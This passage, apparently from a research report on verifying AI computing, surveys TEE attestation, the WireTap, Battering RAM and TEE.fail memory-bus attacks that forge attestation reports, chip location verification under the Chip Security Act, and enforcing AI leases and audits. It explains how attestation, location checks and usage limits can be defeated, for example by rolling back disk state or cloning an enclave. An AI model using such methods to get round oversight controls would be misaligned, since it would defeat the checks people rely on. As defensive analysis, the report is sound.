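| Model maker's test | The provider | A few thousand test requests | The model maker, and the host treating test requests like any others |

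Only the TEE keeps the prompt from the company that runs the model. EigenAI shows how hard it is to avoid TEEs, since its committee reruns private requests inside them. Its key servers use attested key release, and each holds only one piece of the decryption key. The paper lists the operator as never seeing unencrypted data, but it also has the operator run the model and encrypt the request afterwards, which would require an operator outside a TEE to read the prompt.

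Fingerprints and repeated runs also require the checker to have the weights. Outsiders can use these methods on an open-weight model, but only the developer, or someone it trusts with the weights, can use them on a closed one. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because the checker needs only the commitment to the weights, but no one has published figures showing that they work at the scale of a frontier model.

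The cheaper methods are most useful alongside TEEs. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge an attestation for any program, but would still have to produce a fingerprint that matches the advertised weights. Having a committee of five repeat one answer in 100 would add about 5% to the computing bill, comparable to what running the model in a TEE adds.

For a regulator, the main limitation of all these methods is that they check only the answers somebody submits. An operator could pass every check while using its other chips to train an undeclared model.

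## Physical attacks on the hardware and the response to them

Of the methods compared so far, only a TEE hides the prompt from the company that runs the model. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on TEEs, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that require opening the server. Each uses a small device on the connection between the processor and its memory chips. An operator can open its own servers, so these attacks are good evidence of how far attestation can be trusted when the operator is the attacker.

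### Why the encryption leaks

Server processors encrypt a TEE's memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext until the key changes.

Suppose a program keeps a patient's latest test result at one address, where the processor always encrypts "negative" as 215 and "positive" as 738. Someone watching the memory traffic sees 215, 215 and then 738. They cannot decrypt either number, but they know the third result differs from the first two. If they learn from another source that the first result was negative, they can read every later result at that address.

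Server memory encryption also does not protect against replay. Someone who can alter the memory as well as watch it could put the old encrypted value, 215, back, and the processor would accept "negative" as the current result.

Intel's first TEEs, in personal computers, resisted both problems because their encryption changed with every write. But they protected only a few hundred megabytes of memory, and a server may have to protect a terabyte. Encrypting that much memory the same way would severely slow the server, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025).

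Against software attackers, Intel (2026) expects its memory protection to keep data secret, unaltered and safe from replay. Against physical attackers, it offers only partial secrecy and no protection from replay. The secrecy is partial because the encryption protects data from someone who sees the ciphertext once, but not from someone who watches it change.

### What the researchers showed

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
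|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Cost of equipment | About $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| TEEs broken | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Took a key that signs attestation reports | Read and altered protected memory | Took signing keys from fully updated Intel machines |

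Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which only reads memory traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also interferes with that traffic. According to KU Leuven, Intel and AMD had responded to a 2024 attack by the same team with software fixes, and Battering RAM showed that the underlying hardware was still vulnerable.

Of these attacks, *TEE.fail*, by the WireTap researchers Chuang, Seto and colleagues, matters most for AI services because it works on TDX, which Phala, NEAR AI and Apple's machines at Google all use. It showed that an attacker can watch a server's memory traffic for under $1,000, when earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which the server's operator already has.

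The team took a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. With that key they could sign a report about any program, on any computer, without a TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a mid-2026 post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

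A customer who ran every ordinary check would not detect the forged report. Its signature traces back to Intel, and the forger fills in the customer's random number, the current firmware version and the reference value the developer has published, such as 304. The report also contains the forger's public key, so the customer's software encrypts the prompt with that key and the forger can read it.

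The researchers extracted a program's signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but a device on the memory connection can still see the traffic.

### Passing Nvidia's check without a GPU

TEE.fail also defeated Nvidia's attestation without breaking an Nvidia chip. Nvidia's report does not identify the virtual machine that uses the GPU, so the CPU's side has to provide that link. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's report, they presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from their own.

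The researchers used this against a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix text and runnable code) and a front end for a language model. Both applications passed Nvidia's check while their work ran outside any TEE. Goodin quotes the researchers as saying they did not own a GPU.

Targon has the CPU sign data that includes the GPU's report, but this would not help against a stolen Intel key, because the thief could sign data containing any GPU report. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs, but TEE.fail breaks TDX, which leaves the physical controls.

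### Which services they tested

The TEE.fail researchers attacked copies of the services instead of the live systems.

- **dstack.** The two applications above ran on this framework. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the attack breaks TDX's guarantees for everything built on it, which includes Phala's and NEAR AI's services.
- **BuilderNet.** This network assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month. A malicious operator could read confidential orders and trade ahead of them.
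- **Secret Network.** The team obtained the master key that protects all of its confidential transactions.
- **Automata.** Its blockchain programs verify Intel reports for other projects, and its test network accepted a forged one.

WireTap had already examined four blockchain projects: Phala, Secret Network, Crust and IntegriTEE (The Hacker News, 2025). Many such networks let strangers contribute machines, so requiring a valid attestation report was often the main protection for the network's secrets.

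Secret Network responded by admitting only machines on a list it already knew. It later let machines on Microsoft's Azure join automatically, because Microsoft vouches for them. According to the Ritual employee, every network that published a response either already screened its operators or began to, and none said it would stay open to anyone with a valid report.

### The chipmakers' position

Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as flaws in their products. Intel cites a 2021 paper that already excluded them, and it did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds three newer generations of Xeon processors to the affected list but does not change the company's position. AMD planned no fixes for Battering RAM or TEE.fail, according to its bulletins *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments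 through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

Existing chips cannot be patched because the encryption engine is a circuit in the processor. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update (a patch to the processor's built-in instructions) can change how it works. A new chip could use stronger encryption, but an Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would involve significant trade-offs in the cost of running servers. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

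Two measures offer partial protection. Recent Xeon processors have an integrity mode that stores a check value with each small block of memory and detects some alterations. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM, but it does not stop replay. It also uses space that normally holds error-correcting codes, which makes the server less reliable. The other measure is to add a changing counter to each piece of sensitive data before encryption, which keeps the ciphertext from repeating. TEE.fail proposes a layout in which the counter takes as much room as the data, so protected data would need twice the memory.

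The exclusion of physical attacks is defensible, but customers could easily miss it. Goodin found more than a dozen organisations whose public descriptions of TEEs were confusing, misleading or false on this point. Nvidia had described its protection as covering "anyone with physical access to the servers", and Anthropic had written of "protections against physical attacks". Some companies add their own defences. Meta told Goodin that its WhatsApp system would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's TEE.

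### New attacks and fixes in 2026

Attackers may not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. Someone with that secret could work out the key for any firmware version, so an updated version number in a Milan attestation report is no longer strong evidence that the firmware is up to date. Milan is an older generation, but cloud providers keep servers for years.

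In August, *DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach behind Battering RAM to Arm processors. The attack broke Arm's TrustZone, an isolation feature, starting from an ordinary program with no control of the operating system.

AMD has fixed one recent flaw that requires physical access to exploit. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes the flaw, which could let an attacker run their own code on the security processor inside AMD's chips. AMD again placed the attack outside its threat model but released fixes as an extra defence, starting in November 2025, nine months before the bulletin. Firmware, unlike the memory encryption engine, can be replaced on a working machine.

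### The missing evidence of custody

Without a hardware fix, the main defence is to keep attackers away from the machine, so a customer needs to know who holds it. Ordinary attestation does not show this. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin, "I don't even have a way to verify where the server is." The Ritual employee compared the evidence hosts offered in mid-2026.

| Host | Evidence of custody | Main gap |
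|---|---|---|
| AWS (Nitro) | Amazon's signature, which also covers the software | No protection from an Amazon insider with physical access |
| Microsoft Azure | A certificate chain that leads to Microsoft | Intel's measurement covers Microsoft's software layer, not the customer's operating system |
| Google Cloud | None for ordinary confidential virtual machines | A report looks the same wherever the machine is |
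| OVH and OpenMetal | None | A report looks the same wherever the machine is |
| Phala | Witnesses, through Proof of Cloud | Early, and each processor needs its own check |

Amazon's evidence is the simplest to check because a single signature covers everything, but only Amazon vouches for it. On Azure, customers learn more about where the machine is than about what it runs. Microsoft has published the source code of the layer that Intel measures, but outsiders cannot rebuild it and match the result to a running machine.

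Google Cloud, by contrast, passes on Intel's standard evidence without a proprietary layer, but adds no signature of its own. Google publishes the firmware file that its confidential machines start from, so anyone with a TDX server could run that file at home and produce a matching report. Customers who need Google's signature can use Confidential Space, a managed service that runs containers but not whole virtual machines. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie ordinary reports to its own machines by the end of June 2026. Apple did not depend on that work because it keeps its own ledger of the Google hardware it uses.

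### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's answer to the custody problem is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from three Intel engineers, defines the statement's format.

1. The evidence from an Intel TEE includes an identifier unique to that machine.
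2. The owner, or another party that vouches for the owner, signs a statement that pairs the identifier with the owner's name.
3. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then looks for a statement with the same identifier.
4. The customer decides whether to trust the named owner and the signer.

Suppose an attacker steals the signing key of machine 5512, which is in a basement. Intel's certificate ties the key to that identifier, so every report forged with the key carries the number 5512. If a cloud company has signed statements only for machines 7001 to 7999, the verifier finds no match and rejects the report.

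If a dishonest technician steals the key of machine 7040 instead, reports forged anywhere will match a valid statement. The owner can reset the machine, which gives it a new identifier, but verifiers that still hold the old statement may keep accepting it until it expires. The draft has no way to cancel a statement early, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods, and a service that depends on these statements should require them.

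The statement also names an owner but does not describe the owner's guards or locks. If the owner signs for its own machines, the scheme only helps customers who already trust that owner.

In mid-2026 the Ritual employee reported that Intel had not shipped the tools for its scheme, that owners had to distribute the statements separately, and that hosts had reason to wait for a planned version that puts the statement inside the attestation report. By September, according to Sakurai, Intel was shipping the feature with its attestation software. The standard is still a draft. Adoption by hosts is the larger gap, since none of Google, OVH and OpenMetal had begun signing when the Ritual employee compared them.

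The scheme covers only Intel machines. AMD can give a registered cloud company its own signing key, so that a report shows which company's machine produced it, but AMD intends this for cloud companies, not for every organisation that owns servers. Sakurai, of the Japanese confidential-computing company Acompany, proposes a version for Intel, AMD and Arm chips in which any organisation can itself sign and cancel the identifiers of its machines. In tests the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The system is a prototype, and Sakurai tested the Arm version only in an emulator because no production hardware existed.

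### The Proof of Cloud registry

A host may be unable or unwilling to sign for its machines. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of companies that use TEEs, sends people to verify that specific processors are under a given provider's control, and records the result. Secret Network, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced a joint effort as part of their response to TEE.fail, and Phala also participates.

The alliance has planned three levels, but only the first, which relies on human witnesses, was working in mid-2026. The second would link a processor's attestation to a TPM, a separate security chip on the host, using a design from the paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025). Sakurai objects that TPMs have their own flaws and that the paper's method takes 300 to 550 milliseconds per check. The third level would monitor machines continuously.

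The alliance also promises in its charter to keep a public, append-only list of verified hardware, but in mid-2026 outsiders could not search it. Visitors to the project's website could submit a report, which the site checked through Phala and Nillion. A Phala customer who relied on the result would be trusting a group that includes Phala. A physical inspection also covers a machine on only one day, so somebody could move or alter it afterwards. Even so, this is the only scheme in the comparison in which people outside the host's company vouch for the host.

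### What protection remains

After these attacks, some people conclude that TEEs still make spying inside a guarded data centre much harder. Others conclude that TEEs have failed at their purpose, because a customer still has to trust whoever holds the machine.

The first view relies on the physical security of large clouds' data centers. Google uses armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. TEE.fail's equipment can fit in a briefcase, and published estimates of how long the attack takes range from 3 to 15 minutes, but someone still has to bring the equipment in, open a running server and leave without a colleague noticing. Memory encryption also still stops an administrator from reading a customer's data through software. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before joining Apple, argues that its purpose is "making compelled disclosure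 of customer data technically too expensive". Glaze says a cloud company would not risk its business by ordering staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could expose it.

HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin he was surprised that Intel and AMD excluded physical access "when it's the entire point". Many customers bought confidential computing so they would not have to trust the cloud company, and these attacks mean they have to trust it again.

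A government could also use legal orders instead of a briefcase of attack equipment. The Ritual employee points to US national security letters, which are secret demands for records that the recipient may not disclose. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. An agency could press the cloud company for access to the systems around a TEE and the chipmaker for a machine's keys. Getting keys this way is speculative, since nobody outside the chipmakers knows which keys they keep. But a statement vouching for who has custody of a machine would not protect against an owner acting under orders.

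I think both views are correct, but for different customers. A hospital that uses a large cloud mainly fears hackers, careless administrators and other tenants, and a TEE still protects it from most of them. For a customer of an anonymous host, a valid Intel attestation report now gives little assurance without evidence of who has physical custody of the machine.

Running the same request on several hosts and comparing their answers makes the result more reliable, but it makes the prompt less private because every host receives it. Suppose each of four hosts has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest. A false answer goes unnoticed only if all four cheat in the same way, which happens at most once in 160,000 cases. The chance that at least one of them spies on the prompt is about 18.5%.

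Closed models are hardest to protect when they run in a customer's own building. A company that runs Gemini on its own Intel server has the physical access that TEE.fail requires and can spend months on the attack. Google records the server's identifying numbers before installation, but a list of approved machines doesn't protect against an attacker who owns one of them. An attestation report forged with that machine's key could cause a key server to release the decryption key for the weights. Contracts, technicians' visits and the customer's wish to keep receiving new models probably protect the weights more than memory encryption does in this setting.

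## Lucid Computing and Nvidia: proving where a chip is

Intel's ownership statements and the Proof of Cloud registry help a customer learn who holds a machine. The US government has a similar problem with exported chips. It restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China but has little evidence of where a chip goes after its first sale. Nvidia and Lucid Computing, a start-up that builds tools for checking AI hardware, are both developing ways to provide this evidence, which Congress may soon require.

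Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how smugglers usually work. A shell company in Malaysia or another country where the import is legal buys the GPUs, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The article also cites a Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export rules, has too few resources to track every shipment.

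### Timing a signed reply

Ordinary attestation does not solve this problem, because a genuine GPU's report looks the same in Malaysia and in China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an IAPS paper, compares several ways to establish location and rates those based on signal delay the most promising. The basic signal exchange has three steps.

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
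2. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the machine around it sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. If a second landmark in Bangkok measures a 13-millisecond round trip, the chip is also within 1,300 km of Bangkok, which rules out Singapore but not Kuala Lumpur.

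An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply or sending it on a detour. Making it look nearer is much harder, because the reply cannot leave until the chip has signed it. The random number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the signature in advance.

Slow networks can still cause false alarms. A chip in Kuala Lumpur whose traffic takes a roundabout route might reply to Singapore in 25 milliseconds, which would not rule out southern China. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since a single fast reply proves that the chip is near.

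The time the chip needs to sign also loosens the limit. If signing takes 15 milliseconds and the signal's round trip takes 10, the total of 25 milliseconds only puts the chip within 2,500 km. The landmark can subtract the signing time, but it has to be sure that no chip can sign faster. If it subtracts 15 milliseconds and a smuggler finds a way to sign in 3, a chip 2,200 km away would reply in 25 milliseconds and appear to be within 1,000 km.

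Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious estimate would place a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds within 1,500 km of the landmark. That still rules out mainland China in the Singapore example.

Finally, the method depends on the chip's key staying secret. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it on an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer every test on time while the GPU worked in China. Physical attacks have already extracted such keys from Intel processors, though not from Nvidia's GPUs. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each GPU by physical traits of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Larger tests would need to include attempts to imitate the traits, since a smuggler would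 have an incentive to do so.

There is little public evidence on accuracy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, for a best-case accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km). A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so achieving this accuracy would require a nearby landmark and a very predictable signing time. An error of 20 miles would be more than small enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 but gives no measured error for it.

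### Lucid Computing's passports

Lucid's product documentation is for organisations that run AI agents or host their own models. These organisations receive an AI Passport, a record of the hardware and software that handled a piece of work. Each part of the system gets the highest of three grades if it has a verified hardware report, the middle grade if a certificate identifies it, and the lowest if only an access key does. A reader can therefore see, for example, that a privacy filter ran in a TEE and another check ran outside one.

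According to Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification*, the customer can download the processor's signed report behind a passport, along with the other evidence a verifier needs, and check the signature using tools and certificates from AMD, Intel or Nvidia, without relying on Lucid's verification service. As the guide acknowledges, the customer still has to trust Lucid's registry, which supplies the reference values, to know what the software does. Lucid's description of this process as trusting only the hardware vendor's cryptography is therefore too strong. The guide also warns that a report describes one moment and advises customers to repeat the check.

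The evidence has no field for location, so an export official could not determine where the chip was from a passport alone. Lucid's separate approach, Sovereignty Certificates, is meant to prove a chip's location and identity. MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a page from a research training programme, lists the approach as a topic for students working with Kristian Rönn, Lucid's co-founder. The open questions include how the certificates can fail and which of their guarantees hold under real network conditions.

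### Lucid's European testbed

Lucid is also building a test site at a government-funded research institute in Europe, where the equipment will run alongside the institute's normal work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the first set-up, which has two servers with eight H100s each. This set-up will test claims about where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they run.

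The location test relies more on server identity and audits than on signal delay. A small control board in each server starts before the main computer, checks the firmware of the other parts and gives the server an identity that is hard to copy. Auditors then compare that identity with the server's physical location. Another machine in the cluster combines this with other evidence and issues a signed receipt. Each receipt is linked to the one before, so nobody can remove one unnoticed. A regulator could check the receipts without seeing the institute's data or models.

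The institute's specialists will try to defeat the system, and Lucid will not see their plan in advance. They intend to replace the software stored on chips, forge attestations, falsify power readings and tamper with the machines. One target is for the system to detect any unauthorised move of the GPUs. Lucid has promised to publish the results, including failures. It has no results to report yet and expects the work to take 18 months.

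This is a good way to test location claims, because the attackers will control the building and the machines, as a smuggler would. The main weakness is that the institute agreed to take part, whereas an operator under export controls could refuse to install the board or leave some of its servers off the list. Lucid acknowledges that it cannot check undeclared chips, that nobody has solved scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the result will not be strong enough to verify a treaty.

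### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) gave the first public description of Nvidia's method in December 2025, reporting that the company had privately demonstrated optional location software. The software uses the GPU's confidential-computing features and estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to a passage of the story quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*. It would be available first on Blackwell chips.

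NVIDIA then announced a monitoring service that customers could choose to install. The company emphasised that the software could read data from a GPU but not change its settings, and that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026, after early trials by the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. Most of its features help operators find overheating or faulty GPUs.

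An operator installs an agent, a small open-source program, on each machine. The agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service and collects the GPU's attestation evidence, which Nvidia's attestation service checks daily or on request. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence can do this for Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not for Hopper. This limit matters for smuggling because the H100s that Transformer says vendors sell openly in Shenzhen are Hopper chips.

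An operator can export an inventory to show to an auditor. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* lists its contents:

- serial numbers and other identifiers for the machine and its GPUs
- the machine's public internet address
- its city, country and coordinates
- the result of the latest attestation check
- the dates on which the operator added the machine and, if applicable, removed it

Machines stay listed in the inventory after they are removed, so an auditor could ask where they went. Nvidia can sign the exported file. Signed PDF reports arrived in version 1.5, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes.

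Nvidia's signature proves that the file came from Nvidia and that nobody has altered it since. The GPU's signature covers its firmware and configuration, and the coordinates are a separate entry. If Nvidia looked them up from the machine's internet address, an operator could fake them by sending traffic through a computer in another country. A timed reply would be much harder to fake. The inventory also groups machines by "compute zone", but the operator's agent supplies this label, according to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, so it is not independent evidence of a site.

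On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites. According to *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026), Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins or exactly how it will verify location during audits. The number of GPUs enrolled is weak evidence about smuggling, since honest operators have the least reason to refuse.

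Nvidia knows its chips better than anyone, but it has a conflict of interest as the verifier. If it found that a large customer had moved chips to China, it would lose that customer and could expose its own failures. A regulator would have stronger evidence if it ran some of the landmarks itself and received the chips' signed replies directly.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law, but Congress was close to passing it as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it. Both chambers still had to pass the final package, as they have done with the defence bill every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

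The requirement has changed since Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025.

- **May 2025, as introduced.** Cotton's bill is S. 1705 in the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The companion text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gives the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before export.
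- **July 2025, a draft replacement.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also accept regular site audits, or a US company's certificate that it still controls the chips. Timed replies to a landmark are one option among several.
- **August 2025, a proposed amendment.** A text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) allows one year and requires a mechanism that "permits location verification". Like the original bill, it also includes a duty to report, here for companies licensed to export the chips.
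- **June 2026, another proposed amendment.** A text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) begins with a government assessment of possible mechanisms and incentives for the industry to adopt them.

A House committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The Act would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diverted chips (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The Senate's defence bill already contained the Act in November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

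Eastland describes the version in the final package as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. If the "or" stays in the text, a signed inventory like Nvidia's might be enough, and an exporter might never have to time a reply from the chip. The Commerce Department would then largely decide how strong the evidence has to be.

According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the original Senate bill also provided for a one-year study of measures beyond location checks, including protection against tampering and checks on what a chip computes. Commerce could later make these measures compulsory.

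### The argument over tracking

Supporters mainly argue that the current rules are failing. The committee vote came in the same month that US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to. The White House's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, also called for exploring location verification.

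In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer already accused of helping restricted chips reach China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that US intelligence officials had concluded the former executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. The scandal made Nvidia's objections politically easier to dismiss, though it has little bearing on whether location verification works.

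Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and might be infeasible. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, responds that Nvidia itself called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes exist on the H100. It also objects to the trade groups' demand that tracking be validated at global scale before it is required, since only wide use could provide that validation. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence has further weakened the feasibility objection. It is still unclear whether the method can withstand a determined smuggler, and neither prototypes nor voluntary enrolment show that it can.

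Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking features would give hackers a new target and that operators could route location checks through other computers. Rerouting could defeat checks that use internet addresses but not checks that time replies, because a detour only adds delay. The hacking risk is harder to answer, because a database of the world's AI chip locations would be valuable to a thief or a foreign military. Hoefer also points out that a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would not show which. A separate US rule on remote access, in force since 19 November, addresses that problem.

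Few estimates of the cost exist. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon says that building in location tracking would have raised the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5, largely because programming it requires secure rooms. This is a poor guide to the cost for GPUs, which sell for thousands of dollars and already contain a signing key. The burden on operators may matter more. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules could slow sales to customers who have already passed background checks. He would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approved.

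Nvidia has objected most strongly on the grounds of buyers' trust. In August 2025 it said that its chips do not have kill switches and should not be required to have them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely without its user's consent. Location verification does not need one, but buyers have some reason to link the two because Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill, proposes in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025) combining proof of location with time-limited licences for chips.

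Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the Act with a 1998 law that put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The article also warns that buyers could turn to China's Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite warning is reasonable, but Huawei's growth came before any tracking requirement, so that growth is better evidence about export limits in general.

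Some companies would gain from the Act. Firms that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments back it, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026).

China's reaction gives some support to the worry about trust. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In November 2026 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed the spying claims around Nvidia as an attempt to smear Beijing, though he was not responding to the tracking requirement. The Act is meant to keep advanced chips from China, so it mainly puts at risk the trust of buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which can legally import the chips and would have to accept the tracking.

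## Using attestation to check rules on AI

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not which model it is training. Many proposed rules on AI concern how much computing went into a model, which safety tests it passed, or which filters screen its answers. Several groups have tried to adapt attestation to check compliance with such rules.

### Company policies and public rules

Sellers of confidential computing also use the word "governance", usually for a company's control over its own AI systems. *How OPAQUE Enables Hardware-enforced AI Governance* (Poddar, 2026), a conference talk by OPAQUE's co-founder, addresses companies whose AI systems may be leaking data. Such a company writes its own rules and suffers if its staff or suppliers break them, so it wants the evidence to be accurate.

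An operator may gain by faking attestation when a law or treaty requires it. Voluntary promises fall somewhere between that case and an ordinary commercial service. In 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which states a belief that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated security agreements over foreign investments, notes that the accord doesn't legally compel the companies to change. Those investment agreements have to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Attestation can help with verifying and monitoring, but somebody with legal power still has to write the rules and punish breaches.

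### A leased model with a meter and an off-switch

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, built an early demonstration with the start-up Mithril Security. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a custodian that leases a powerful model to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines. The partners packaged the model in an Intel SGX enclave with software that reports how much computing the borrower uses and lets the custodian shut the model down. The borrower cannot remove either function without changing the enclave's measurement.

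The partners released the code but no speed or cost figures. They warned that the system was not necessarily ready to deploy, because it ran on CPUs and some hardware attacks still needed fixing. The warning proved justified when WireTap later extracted an SGX signing key. Google now sells a connected version of Gemini that works similarly, shutting down when it loses contact with Google. The institute envisioned a more political use, in which the United States would lease advanced models to allied countries without handing over the weights or seeing the allies' data.

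A usage limit is harder to enforce than an off-switch. Suppose the lease allows 1,000 answers a day and the enclave saves its count to disk. The borrower could use up the limit by noon and then restore the morning's copy of the disk, or run two copies of the enclave with separate counts, and get 2,000 answers either way. For this kind of reason, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governance needs hardware that preserves its state and prevents cloning. The custodian could keep the count on its own server instead, but the leased model would then need a connection. Wherever the count is kept, it covers only the leased model, so the borrower can run anything else unmetered.

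### Safety tests inside a TEE

When a regulator wants a model tested, the developer does not want to hand over the weights, and the auditor does not want to reveal the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) puts the weights and the questions inside a TEE.

1. If the model is too big for the TEE, the developer can first load it into another TEE, which quantizes it and signs a statement linking the smaller version's hash to the original's.
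2. The developer and the auditor each check the testing machine's attestation, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test.
3. The machine runs the test in a sandbox, an area cut off from the rest of its software, and releases a single score.
4. It signs a report linking the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the report in a transparency log.
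5. When a member of the public later uses the model, the serving machine loads only weights whose hash matches the log. Each reply comes with a signed record linking the model, the score, the prompt and the answer.

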